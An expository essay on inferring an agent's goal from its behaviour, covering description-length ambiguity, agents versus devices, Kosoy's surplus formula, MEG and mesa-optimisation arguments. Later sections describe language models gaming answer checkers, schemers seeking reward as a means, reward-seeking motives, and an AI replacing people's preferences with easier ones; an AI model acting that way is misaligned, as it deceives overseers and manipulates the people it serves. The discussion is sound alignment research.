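The proof does not refer to humans, so its bounds apply unchanged to a trained network's policy. The conjecture does not carry over directly, because it rests on facts about anchoring, culture and the history of psychology. A mouse that reaches the cheese efficiently in every maze may well resemble the rational agent in the table, and its shortest pair would then be a path-finder and R_cheese.

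The problem is worse for simple policies. "Always press left" takes a few bits to write down, so the indifferent pair, which copies the policy, takes only a few more. The pair a person would give, in which the mouse finds its way to cell 1, must include a way of finding routes, so it is probably longer. A network's bias towards simple functions makes simple policies more likely, and so makes it more likely that the indifferent pair is the shorter description.

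Anyone with a network's weights can inspect them, which is an advantage over studying a person. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this in an appendix, using the example of a poker player called Alice. She has a full house and loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards. That is unlikely, but he has been betting as though he held it. Alice decides to call. She may want to win money and have estimated her chances from the cards, or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

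We could tell them apart by looking at Alice's program. One version computes her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the other computes it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. But this works only if the variable named "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning, and a network's weights have no names.

An agent's goal can be ambiguous even when its program is completely clear. The essay *humans have no values* describes an agent that presses button 0 until an outsider presses X, then presses button 1 until the next press of X, and so on. The same program fits three interpretations. The agent may want to press button 0, with X acting as a kind of coercive brain surgery. It may want to press button 1, with X freeing it from a constraint. Or X may change which button it enjoys pressing.

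In another appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann apply this to people whom an AI has manipulated. Someone under the influence of drugs or propaganda still has a policy, and in a pair with a fully rational planner, their goal is now what they were made to want. The manipulation counts as an override only in a pair where the goal is unchanged and the change in behavior is attributed to the planner. An AI that is slightly unsure which description is right might choose to replace a person's preferences with ones that are easier to satisfy.

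*Learning human preferences* distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent: its behaviour, its algorithm, and its algorithm with parts labelled as "beliefs", "preferences" and so on. It argues that simplicity is a good guide for inferring the algorithm from behaviour, but not for inferring the labels from the algorithm. One can shrink the "preferences" part to a wire that only passes information along, and call everything else the "action selector". This labelling is simpler than a sensible one because it doesn't require specifying where the parts begin and end. It is almost exactly the indifferent pair.

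Experiments on real networks support the distinction between recovering a policy and separating it into a goal and a planner. In *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026), a language model examined the weights of small game-playing networks and reported which action each would take after 15 histories of play. It got 528 of 540 actions right, but this recovers only the policy, which is the easier task.

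Recovering the mechanism is harder. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exactly one of the two inputs is 1", then searched exhaustively for explanations. They found 85 parts of the network that could each compute the function alone. Each part had an average of 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates, giving more than 45,000 explanations. Most of these were incompatible with one another, and preferring the simplest did not single one out. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, so larger networks trained on more tasks may be less ambiguous than this one, but wider networks had far more explanations.

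*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about the inside of a network that is close to the claim that any goal fits any policy. To show that a network implements an algorithm, researchers look for a map from the network's internal activity to the algorithm's variables. If this map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under mild assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues also perfectly matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for a grammatical task. The algorithm's structure then comes entirely from the map, just as the policy comes entirely from a planner that ignores its goal.

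Requiring the map to be linear removes the problem, but it relies on an assumption about how networks store information. The weights still carry some evidence, because a perfect match required a simpler and simpler map as the language models trained. An analyst who penalizes explanations for longer maps can therefore distinguish a network that has learned an algorithm from one that hasn't. It is less clear whether the same penalty would distinguish a goal from its negation, because a map that swaps the labels "good" and "bad" is hardly any longer.

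Engineers can also inspect the training process, and they know which reward they used. For humans, the rough counterpart of training is evolution. Armstrong and Mindermann mention treating human biases as rational adaptations to an ancestral environment, but object that this requires human goals to be roughly evolution's goals, "which is certainly not the case". The mouse that earned its reward at the cheese and then ran to the corner shows the same gap between the training reward and the learned goal. Reinforcement strengthens whatever earns reward, which is a reason to doubt the anti-greedy pair. But to infer the mouse's goal from this, one has to assume that training produces agents that competently pursue some goal.

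### Counting computing time

Description length ignores how long a program runs, so it doesn't penalize the greedy pair for wasting computation. To choose a move, the greedy planner evaluates R_π for each of the four actions, and each evaluation runs the whole policy. Perhaps a measure that also penalized running time would rule out these degenerate pairs.

Armstrong and Mindermann try two such measures in their first appendix. One adds the logarithm of the running time to the length, and the other adds the running time itself. Neither measure penalises the indifferent pair, because its planner ignores the goal and takes as long to run as the policy. For the greedy pair, running the policy four times instead of once adds only two bits on the logarithmic measure. On the other measure, if the policy takes 1,000 steps, the extra 3,000 steps add 3,000 bits. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this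 penalty by letting the planner read the reward function's program. If the program has the form "1 if this is what π does, otherwise 0", the planner runs π once and takes that action. Otherwise it behaves like the ordinary greedy planner. The modified planner therefore always chooses the same actions as the ordinary one, but takes less time on reward functions of that form.

Penalizing computation time changes which policies count as simple, and brute-force chess would no longer be one of them. But the penalty applies to the policy, so it applies equally to every pair of goal and planner that produces that policy, including the true pair.

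Other fixes have similar problems. Limiting only the length of the goal doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, whose goal is zero, and limiting only the planner doesn't exclude the greedy pair. Requiring the goal and planner to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs but allows mixtures, such as a mouse that is indifferent in mazes with an odd number of walls and greedy in the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann see no reason to expect the true pair to be simpler than these mixtures.

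### Choosing the language

The remaining option is to choose a language that makes the true pair short, though the notion of a c-reasonable language limits how far this can go. In the extreme case, the true pair would be the single bit "0". Copying its policy into the planner would then produce an extremely long description, so c would be enormous.

Less extreme languages have the same problem. Suppose a language includes a full catalogue of human biases, which shortens the biased agent's true pair from 1,300 bits to 800. The policy's description also gets shorter, because the policy can be specified through the true pair. If c is still 50, each degenerate pair takes at most 850 bits. For the same reason, the true pair can be at most c bits shorter than a degenerate pair in any c-reasonable language. The catalogue is a real improvement, since it can make the true pair slightly shorter than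 the degenerate pairs instead of much longer. It can't make the true pair much shorter than them unless ignoring a goal or reversing two signs also takes many bits in that language.

Compiling such a catalogue also requires deciding which human quirks are biases. Armstrong and Mindermann call such decisions *normative assumptions*. These are assumptions about the goal or the planner that can't be deduced from observation, and they let an algorithm concentrate on sensible decompositions. People must share many of them, since they constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set would be enough, with data supplying the rest, but they don't estimate how many bits that set would take.

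## Criteria for saying that a policy has a goal

Researchers have proposed several assumptions for ruling out degenerate pairs, and these assumptions give different results in three simple cases. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is colder than its setting and off when the room is warmer. A mouse in the five-cell corridor always presses left. An otherwise strong chess player never notices that an enemy knight can move backwards, so she loses her queen whenever a retreating knight can take it. Most people would say that the chess player wants to win, that the mouse may not want anything, and that the thermostat is a borderline case.

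### Fixing the planner

Inverse reinforcement learning usually fixes the planner in advance, as optimal or Boltzmann-rational, and then looks for goals that would produce the policy. This excludes planners that ignore their goal or minimise it, but still allows goals that restate the policy, such as the one in the greedy pair. By this criterion every deterministic policy, including the thermostat's and the mouse's, has a goal. Fixing the planner therefore can't show that a system has a goal, though it can help an observer choose between goals.

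Assuming that the chess player is optimal leads to a worse error. Her blunder loses games, so if she is optimal, she can't simply want to win. The observer has to find a goal that makes the blunder worthwhile, such as "win, but let retreating knights take the queen".

Allowing for noise only delays this conclusion. Suppose a noisy player who wants to win would leave her queen to a retreating knight 1% of the time, while the longer goal makes the blunder almost certain. Each blunder then favours the longer goal by 100 to 1, or about 6.6 bits. If the extra clause takes 100 bits to state, the longer goal becomes more probable after 16 blunders, and a coach who trusted this inference would stop warning her about knights. Assuming more noise does little to prevent this, because the same noise would apply to the rest of her game, which she plays well.

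A natural repair is to measure the agent's abilities and build them into the planner. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes such a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues. They use controlled tests to estimate what an agent can do, work out the best behaviour open to an agent with those abilities, and see how close the agent comes to it on a task. If the chess player also misses retreating knights in a set of puzzles, the blunder should be attributed to the planner. But the puzzles measure her ability only if she is trying to solve them, and a player who enjoyed losing her queen to knights might fail them on purpose.

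### Counting a goal only if it compresses

Another approach is to attribute a goal only when doing so makes the behaviour shorter to describe. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) illustrates the general idea with a picture of 900 black and white dots. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form black bars with a few errors, one can instead send a much shorter message, such as "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88, …". Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

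He applies this to beliefs and desires, which he regards as patterns in behaviour that people use to make predictions. In chess, he says, assuming that an opponent is trying to win usually eliminates only about 90% of the legal moves. Cutting the options to a tenth still saves about 3.3 bits per move, or more than 130 bits over 40 moves. The player therefore has a real pattern of trying to win, and her blunder is an exception to it, like the stray dots. Because the blunder is systematic, one rule can cover every instance. Compression alone doesn't show whether the exception is a mistake or a second desire, since the rule is about as long either way.

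Dennett also considers shortening the message by giving each picture a name and sending only the name. But the system needs a name for each of the 2^900 possible pictures, so the longest names take 900 bits. Similarly, a goal that restates the policy, such as "do what π does", is short only in a language that already has a short name for π.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison into a calculation. They describe a system either as a *device*, which maps inputs directly to outputs, or as an *agent*, which pursues a goal. They average the probability of the observed actions over many possible devices to get M_d, and over many possible agents to get M_g. Giving the two kinds of description equal odds beforehand, they obtain

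P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

In experiments by Orseau and colleagues, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle can be described as a device or as an agent. A device chooses its move based on what is directly in front of it and its last move, which gives 24 combinations and about 10^14 possible rules. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons and takes a best step with probability 1 − ε, where ε is an unknown error rate. They report the negative logarithm of the probability of each description, so lower numbers mean a better explanation.

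| Behaviour of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

These are natural logarithms, so the difference of 6.9 for the straight run means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The calculation still classified the inefficient route as an agent's, because the balloon was hard to reach. It classified a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall as a device. It also classified the random walk as a device, with 92% probability, but this means little because the calculation compares only two descriptions, and both scored worse than the 138.6 that guessing each move at one in four would have scored.

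A wrong assumption about the planner, or how a system pursues its goals, can make a goal-seeking system look like a device. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned away before reaching it and went to another. The device description scored 64.5 (lower is better). An agent with a single fixed goal scored 92.1, because half the journey looked like a long series of mistakes, and the odds favoured a device by about 10^12 to 1. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents that occasionally change their goal, the agent score fell to 30.3, and the odds favoured an agent by about 7 × 10^14 to 1.

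Orseau and colleagues follow Dennett in finding the two descriptions of the thermostat about equally simple. "If it is too cold, heat" is as short as "keep the temperature near the setting". "Always press left" is simpler to describe as a device than as something with a goal. The chess player resembles their example of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. A direct description of that network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

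The comparison depends, however, on which devices one allows. If a device can be any program, it can contain a planner and a goal. Orseau and colleagues note that describing an agent as a device then takes at most the length of this planner in extra bits, so the agent description can never be favored by more than a fixed number of bits. This is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's result that copying a policy adds only a constant to the description length. Orseau and colleagues avoid the problem in their experiments by allowing only devices that react to the last move and the square in front.

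Penalizing devices for computing time would also weaken the result, since brute-force planning is slow. But then almost everything may look like an agent, because the agent description isn't penalized for the time its planning takes. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on the length of the goal, which restores some balance but has no deeper justification. The essay *Goals and short descriptions* connects goals with compression more directly, noting that goal-directed policies are much shorter than typical lookup tables. Being short can't be sufficient for having a goal, though, since the policy "always press left" is even shorter.

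### Beating random policies by more than the goal costs

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy's criterion asks how hard it would be to do as well by chance. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* gives the formula as part of a larger theory of how agents fit into a physical world. Leaving that theory aside, and writing it for a policy π and a goal R, it is

g(R) = −log₂ Pr[a random policy scores at least as well on R as π does].

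If one random policy in 1,024 does as well as π, then g is 10 bits. *PreDCA*, an exposition of Kosoy's approach to alignment, combines this with the length of the goal to give the probability that R is the agent's goal:

q(R|π) ∝ 2^(−K(R)) / Pr[a random policy does as well] = 2^(g(R) − K(R)).

A goal R scores g(R) − K(R), where g(R) rises by one bit each time the share of policies that do at least as well on R as the given policy halves, and K(R) is the length of R's description in bits. Requiring a positive score ensures that the policy does better on R than the length of R's description alone can explain.

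A goal's *surplus* is g(R) − K(R). A goal that merely restates the policy has no surplus, as the following example illustrates. With the mouse and the cheese on different squares, an open 10-by-10 grid has 9,900 states. Suppose the mouse always takes a shortest path to the cheese, and the shortest program for its policy takes 500 bits, of which 50 are for R_cheese and 450 are for the path-finder and the rules of the grid. A reward for making exactly the moves this policy makes also takes about 500 bits, because it has to contain the policy.

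The result depends on the distribution from which random policies are drawn. If every policy is equally likely, a reward function that restates the mouse's policy gets a very high g. Only one policy matches all 9,900 moves, at two bits each, so g is 19,800 bits. For R_cheese, two moves are equally good in 8,100 of the states, so g is only 11,700 bits.

| | Length of goal | Surplus if all policies are equally likely | Surplus if short policies are likelier |
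|---|---|---|---|
| R_cheese | 50 | 11,650 | about 450 |
| Reward for making π's moves | 500 | 19,300 | about 0 |

The last column uses a simplicity prior over policies, which *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* recommends. Under this prior, a 500-bit policy has a probability of about 2^(−500), so g can't be much more than 500 bits for any goal. A goal that restates the policy takes all 500 bits to describe, while R_cheese takes only 50, so R_cheese is more probable by a factor of about 2^450.

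The formula also rules out the other degenerate pairs. If the reward is always zero, every policy does equally well, so g is zero. If a mouse runs straight to the cheese, g is also zero for the goal "avoid the cheese", because every other policy does at least as well on that goal. The formula breaks the tie between a goal and its opposite by assuming that agents are better than chance at getting what they want.

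"Always press left" has little or no surplus, since a policy of a few bits can't have a g of more than a few bits. In the corridor, with the earlier prior that divides a policy's weight by four for each switch, the two policies that reach cell 1 fastest have 25.6% of the total weight. That makes g about 2.0 bits, but specifying one of the five cells as the goal takes 2.3 bits, so the surplus is slightly negative. The thermostat fails in the same way, because its rule is about as short as its goal.

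The chess player easily has a surplus for winning, since very few short programs play as well as she does. But her blunder remains ambiguous. Suppose the clause about knights adds 60 bits to the goal. Perhaps one in 2^60 players as strong as she is would have the same blind spot, so the longer goal also gains 60 bits by fitting her play more closely, and the two goals are about equally probable. This is better than fixing the planner, which made the wrong goal more probable, but it doesn't show that the blunder is a mistake.

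The surplus also has a ceiling if description length ignores computing time, because a short program can then play perfect chess by exhaustive search. A player's surplus can exceed the combined length of the rules and the search program by at most a constant. If the prior penalises slow programs, exhaustive search is no longer a simple way to play well, and a player who plays well with limited computation can have a much larger surplus.

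In the discussion of *PreDCA*, a reader objects that the formula may miss the goals people would endorse if they knew more. People's behaviour may promote happiness as a chemical state of the brain about as well as it promotes some richer kind of happiness. If the chemical state is shorter to describe, the formula favours it, because the length penalty that rules out goals that merely restate a policy also favours simple proxies over the goals they stand in for.

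### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score a goal by how well it predicts what the agent does. They take the Boltzmann-rational policies for a goal, choose the reliability β that best fits the agent, and compare the resulting predictions with random guessing:

MEG(R) = max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(a|s) − log 1/|A|)].

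Here π_β(a|s) is the predicted probability of the action the agent takes, |A| is the number of available actions, and the sum runs over the agent's decisions. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, because it uses the most random policy that achieves a given average reward. Choosing this policy avoids assuming anything else about the agent.

In one example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting β predicts this 80% rate, with an average log probability of −0.50. A coin flip gives −0.69, so the MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. Because the observer fits β to the agent, doubling every reward doesn't change the MEG.

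β can also be negative, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give a negative score to agents that do worse than random. Without that change, a goal and its opposite tie, as they did under a preference for short pairs.

If the observer doesn't know the goal, MEG is the highest score of any goal in some permitted class, so the choice of class matters a great deal. The corridor policy LRLRL looks aimless because the mouse stays in cell 1, shuttles between cells 2 and 3, or shuttles between 4 and 5, depending on where it starts. But if rewards can depend on actions, a reward of one point for each move that LRLRL makes explains the policy perfectly and gives it the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that such a reward can be built for every deterministic policy. They add that measuring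 a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would therefore reveal little.

Their main remedy is to let rewards depend only on chosen variables, such as the mouse's position, and not on its actions. This rules out a perfect score for LRLRL. In cell 1 the mouse enters cell 1 again rather than cell 2, so it must prefer entering 1 to entering 2. Its other choices show that it prefers 2 to 4, 4 to 5, 5 to 3, and 3 to 1. These preferences form a cycle, so no reward for being in particular cells can produce them.

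"Always press left" still gets the maximum MEG score, because it is the only optimal policy for spending time in cell 1. The thermostat also gets the maximum for keeping the room near its setting, if that goal makes each of its choices uniquely best. MEG does not penalise behaviour that has a short description without a goal. The chess player's score depends on which variable is used to define the rewards. If rewards can depend only on whether she wins, draws or loses, she scores highly for winning, and her blunders count as prediction errors. If rewards can depend on every position on the board, a goal that includes the blunders can score higher. Restricting the variable to the result of the game gives the answer most people would want, but it does so by assuming that she cares only about the result.

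MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent must get from one top corner to the other without falling off the cliff between them, while wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. The agent's MEG fell towards zero as it acted at random more often. They then enlarged the target area from one square to four and measured the best policy for each version. The policy's MEG for the true reward fell, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it, but its MEG for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares, as it would if only those squares were its goal. Choosing the goal with the highest MEG would have attributed a narrower goal to the agent than the one that produced the policy.

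MEG also depends on where the agent spends its time. For example, R_cheese and R_corner have the same MEG on the original training mazes. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that testing behaviour under changed conditions might distinguish true goals from ones that correlate with them.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that such problems are more fundamental than the choice of formula. A mouse that chases cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and adding conditions to a goal can produce endless further candidates. They also consider two mice competing for one piece. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, which requires reasoning about the other's reasoning. Exact solutions to such games quickly become infeasible to compute. They conclude that goal-directedness isn't an objective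 property, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. This is right in the sense that someone has to choose the variables, the planner and the language. But the scores are not arbitrary once those choices are made. For example, no choice of rewards for the cells will make LRLRL optimal and its rivals worse.

### Looking for the goal inside the system

An observer who can inspect a system's internals might look for a part that represents the goal. In a thermostat, that part is the dial. Turning it to 22 degrees makes the thermostat heat the room to 22 degrees, without changing how the thermostat works. A mouse that presses left regardless of what it sees need not have such a part.

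If the chess player were a program, her blunder could be easy to classify. Suppose one module lists the legal moves, another searches through them, and a third scores a win as 1 and a loss as 0. The blunder is a fault in the planner if the first module omits backward knight moves, but it is part of the goal if the third module adds a bonus for losing the queen to a knight.

As with Alice the poker player, a trained network's parts have no labels, so someone has to interpret its internal states. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) discusses a proposal to interpret a system's internal states as beliefs, provided the interpretation stays consistent over time. If one state stands for certain beliefs, the next should stand for those beliefs updated on the system's new input. Millhouse (2021) refines Dennett's account with a different condition, that a system contains a pattern to the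 extent that a short program can translate the system's states into the pattern. Like the earlier penalty on longer maps, this condition might not exclude a map that swaps "good" and "bad".

Others train a classifier to recognise goals from examples. Rajcic and Søgaard describe work by Xu and Rivera, who compared the internal activity of models trained with sparse and with dense training signals, on the premise that sparse signals produce goal-directedness. Such a classifier is reliable only to the extent that the premise behind its labels is true.

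*Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* proposes to identify competence first and the goal afterwards. It measures intelligence by how well an agent obtains things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as energy. It then treats a change to an agent, within one design, as a change of goal if it alters the agent's behaviour but not its intelligence. Turning a paperclip maker into a staple maker is an example. Adding a pointless habit, such as digging ditches and filling them in, makes the agent less effective, so the habit counts as a flaw. By analogy, the chess player's blind spot is also a flaw, since she would play better without it. This method assumes that goals and competence vary separately, but the essay gives exceptions. An agent that wants to die quickly, or is very impatient, will gather few resources however capable it is.

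### From criteria to an attribution rule

To produce a prior over goals, a criterion has to supply the weights q(R|π), and not just a yes or no.

| Criterion | Does it supply weights? | Remaining assumption about rationality |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed planner | Yes, with a prior over goals | The agent errs only in the way the planner specifies |
| Agent or device | Yes, including a probability of no goal | The agent takes a best action at a steady rate |
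| Kosoy's formula | Yes | The agent does better on its goal than most simple policies would |
| MEG | Only with an added prior over goals | Costly errors are rarer, and goals concern the chosen variables |
| Internal part | Not yet for trained networks | The observer can tell which part is the goal |

Kosoy's formula is the most useful of these for a simplicity prior, because it compares the length of the goal with the length of the policies that achieve it. In the corridor, an end cell was 4.5 times as probable a goal as an inner cell when q split each policy evenly among the goals it fitted. If q counts a goal only when its surplus is positive, the end cells no longer count, because reaching one has a surplus of −0.4 bits. The inner cells still count, because only 10% of the total weight belongs to policies that reach a given inner cell as fast as possible, which gives that goal a surplus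 of about 1 bit.

LLLLL and RRRRR have two thirds of the weight of the six policies that fit any of the five goals, but under the surplus rule they count as pursuing none of them. The remaining third is divided among the inner cells, with 37.5% of it going to each of cells 2 and 4 and 25% to cell 3. The network's prior over policies is the same in both calculations, but under this rule its bias towards simple policies makes it more likely that the mouse has no goal.

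## Whether training compresses behaviour into a general goal

Under the surplus rule, a bias towards short policies made it more likely that the corridor mouse has no goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a well-known argument that the same bias makes a goal more likely in agents that face harder and more varied tasks. The paper introduced the term *mesa-optimiser* for a trained network that itself searches for plans or actions that score well on some internal objective.

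One of their illustrations is a network that has to get through a single maze with 5,000 two-way forks. A list of the correct turns takes about 5,000 bits, but a program that finds a path through any maze can be much shorter. If training selects for short descriptions, it might produce a general path-finder, even though the network was trained on only one maze.

The argument has three premises:

1. Varied tasks demand complex behaviour.
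2. Training favours compact solutions.
3. A search process with one goal is more compact than many separate rules.

If all three hold, training on varied tasks favours networks that search for ways to achieve a goal. Hubinger and colleagues expected the effect to be strongest when tasks vary a lot in their details but share a structure. In chess and Go, for example, the same kind of guided search works from any position. They expected no such effect in a classifier that learns random noise, because noise has no structure to compress.

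A search program with a goal can take fewer bits than a set of separate rules if there are enough kinds of situation to cover. Suppose each kind needs its own 20-bit rule, while a search program takes 2,000 bits and its goal another 50. The search program and goal together are shorter once there are more than 102 kinds of situation. The saving comes from reusing the search program, so any other goal of about 50 bits would save just as much.

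### Varied tasks with simple solutions

Variety alone doesn't make a task demanding. In a maze without loops, a mouse that always keeps a wall on its right eventually visits every square, so it finds the cheese whatever the layout. It needs to know only its last step and which neighbouring squares are open. The rule stays the same length however much the layouts vary. But it is slow, because the mouse may have to explore most of the maze before it finds the cheese. A reward that shrinks with time favours replacing the rule with a faster one.

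"Complex" is also ambiguous here. A perfect path-finder's behaviour looks complex when written as a table of moves, but it also has a short description. The premise holds for the table, which is all the argument requires.

### Compact functions and compact mechanisms

Most of the evidence that training favours compact solutions is about which functions networks learn. A path-finder and a stored table that make the same moves in every maze compute the same function, so a bias towards simple functions can't favour the path-finder.

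The bias matters if the table covers only the training mazes. The network still has to move in every other maze, and if those moves follow no pattern, its function takes far longer to describe than the path-finder's. A simplicity bias is therefore a reason to expect sensible moves in unfamiliar mazes. We would need further evidence about the network's mechanisms to conclude that it runs a search or contains a goal.

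Some reinforcement learning seems to push models away from compact solutions. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* studies language models after *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. The models were asked to state a rule that fits a set of examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Instead of finding a rule, the trained models systematically listed the label of each train, and the checking program accepted this.

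This is a poor counterexample, because a preference for compact policies can produce long, uninformative answers. The list is longer than the rule, but the policy that produces it may well be shorter, since "write out the labels" works on every puzzle of this kind, while finding the rule takes different reasoning each time.

The open grid used by Elliott and colleagues is a better test of whether training compresses behaviour into a general goal. Going to the cheese is the more general policy because it works wherever the cheese is, yet the network's estimated complexity rose in steps as its regret fell. The agents became more general because general behaviour earned more reward, and that behaviour required a more complex network.

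### Search takes time, and rules can share parts

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that a pressure towards fast computation works against search. A network with a fixed number of layers has little time to search before each move. If it plans by spreading information outward from the cheese, one square per layer, then 15 layers cover 15 squares of corridor, but the route through a large maze can easily be 60 squares long. The network has to rely on learned judgements for the rest, as chess networks do. Recurrent networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly, can search for longer, and so can language models that write out their reasoning.

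The bit count above also left out any overlap between the rules. Rules for different mazes can all use the same machinery for recognising walls, corridors and dead ends. If this shared part takes 500 bits and each rule then adds only 5, the search program becomes the shorter option at 311 kinds of situation instead of 103. The more the rules share, the harder it is to say whether the network has many rules or one method. A network that combines a general route-finder with a few dozen exceptions would be compact without having a single goal.

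Even an agent that pursues goals can have more than one. Consider a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a second model that judges how helpful the answer looks. It could have one motive when there are tests to pass and another when someone will read the answer. If each motive works well in its own context, the two together earn as much reward as a single, general desire for reward would.

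A commenter on *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* suggests that OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, wants to "solve the task" only in certain kinds of coding context, and would not seize control of its own reward if it could. The commenter still expects reinforcement learning to make sufficiently capable models at least partly seek whatever training selects for.

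### Simpler, or better rewarded

Training might produce a general motive for two reasons. The motive may be simpler than the alternatives, in which case the network's prior favours it. Or it may earn more reward across the training environments, in which case training selects for it even if it is complicated.

The free energy formula, F = nG + λ log n, separates the effect of reward, which enters through the regret G, from the effect of simplicity, which enters through λ. If two motives earn the same reward, only their difference in complexity can favour one of them. But nG grows faster than λ log n, so even a slight advantage in reward outweighs any fixed difference in λ once n is large enough.

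*Risks from Learned Optimization* contains a second argument for search, and this one is about reward. Hubinger and colleagues measure the work training does in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. Suppose training can supply P bits in total, and there are N kinds of environment that each need a completely different policy. Training can divide its effort among them, which gives P/N bits to each. Alternatively, it can spend x bits on building a search process that then does f(x) bits of work in every environment by itself. Each environment then gets

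(P − x)/N + f(x).

Let P be 1,000 bits, and suppose a search process takes x = 400 bits to find and contributes f(x) = 50 bits in each environment. With four environments, direct tuning gives each one 250 bits and the search option gives 200. With 20 environments, direct tuning gives 50 and search gives 80. Search gives more when the number of environments, N, is greater than x/f(x), which is 8 here. A simpler search process may take fewer bits to find, so simplicity can lower this threshold, but search has the advantage because it does better in each environment.

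An experiment bears on the simplicity explanation if the competing solutions earn the same reward, or if someone measures how complex they are. A finding that training made a general motive more common does not meet either condition on its own.

### The behavioral selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, built their *behavioral selection model* around a similar division. The model's units are *cognitive patterns*, computations inside an AI that affect its actions. One pattern might make a coding agent write tests before code. Reinforcement learning gives more influence to patterns that cause well-rewarded actions, so a pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads to the pattern being reinforced.

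A motive is a pattern that favours whatever actions it predicts will bring about some result. To estimate how strongly training selects for a motive, one draws a graph of causes and effects. For the coding agent, its actions affect the tests and the helpfulness score, these affect reward, and reward affects how much influence each pattern has once the developers put the AI to use. Three families of motive then do equally well:

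- *Fitness-seekers* want influence for themselves or something that closely causes it, such as reward.
- *Schemers* want something that their later influence would help bring about, so they seek reward as a means.
- *Kludges* are mixtures of narrower motives, such as passing tests in one context and pleasing the reader in another, in proportions that together earn the most reward.

Because all three can produce the same rewarded behaviour, selection can't favour one over the others. In Mallen and Shlegeris's model, the outcome then depends on what they call implicit priors, and simplicity is one of these. A single general motive might take fewer parameters to represent than a collection of narrow ones. But simplicity competes with other priors. Habits that fit one context are quick to run, which favours kludges, and a language model starts reinforcement learning with tendencies it acquired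 by imitating text. Mallen and Shlegeris expect the result to reflect both these priors and the selection pressure.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is simple because reward is a simple goal and an agent that wants it doesn't have to reason about how reward will serve some further end. "Get reward" may be a short goal, but an agent that pursues it must also work out what each grader rewards, which may take complex machinery. A fair comparison between agents with different goals has to count the planning machinery each one needs as well as its goal.

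Selection is also a reason to doubt that training produces kludges. When a new training environment appears, a kludge may have no suitable motive for it, whereas a reward-seeker can try to infer what will score well. The reward-seeker then gets more reward, and training strengthens it. This advantage disappears if developers use only a handful of kinds of reward, because a kludge with one motive for each kind would always have a suitable one.

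### How variety can favour a general motive

A small mathematical model makes this dependence on variety more exact. Each time the agent attempts a task, it either reasons about what the grader wants, with probability p, or relies on habits specific to that task. Let S be the average reward in the first case and L the average reward in the second. The expected reward is then

J = pS + (1 − p)L.

Reinforcement learning adjusts the log-odds of p in the direction that raises J. While p is small, this gives approximately

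dp/dt = A p² (S − L),

where A is the learning speed. The p² makes the start very slow. An agent that rarely thinks about the grader rarely gets the chance to learn that doing so pays. Meanwhile its habits improve with practice, so L rises and the difference S − L shrinks. If habits catch up before p has grown, reward-seeking never takes off.

Now suppose there are N similar environments. If reasoning about graders carries over perfectly from one environment to another, p gets N times as much reinforcement. If habits don't carry over at all, L improves no faster than before. Write H for the difference S − L added up over the whole of training in one environment. Starting from p₀, reward-seeking takes off if N exceeds about

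N* = 1/(A H p₀).

With AH = 50, a starting probability of 1 in 1,000 requires 20 environments, and 1 in 10,000 requires 200. More varied training therefore lets reward-seeking win from a lower starting probability. The result is similar when a fixed amount of training is split among the environments, because each habit then gets less training and takes longer to catch up.

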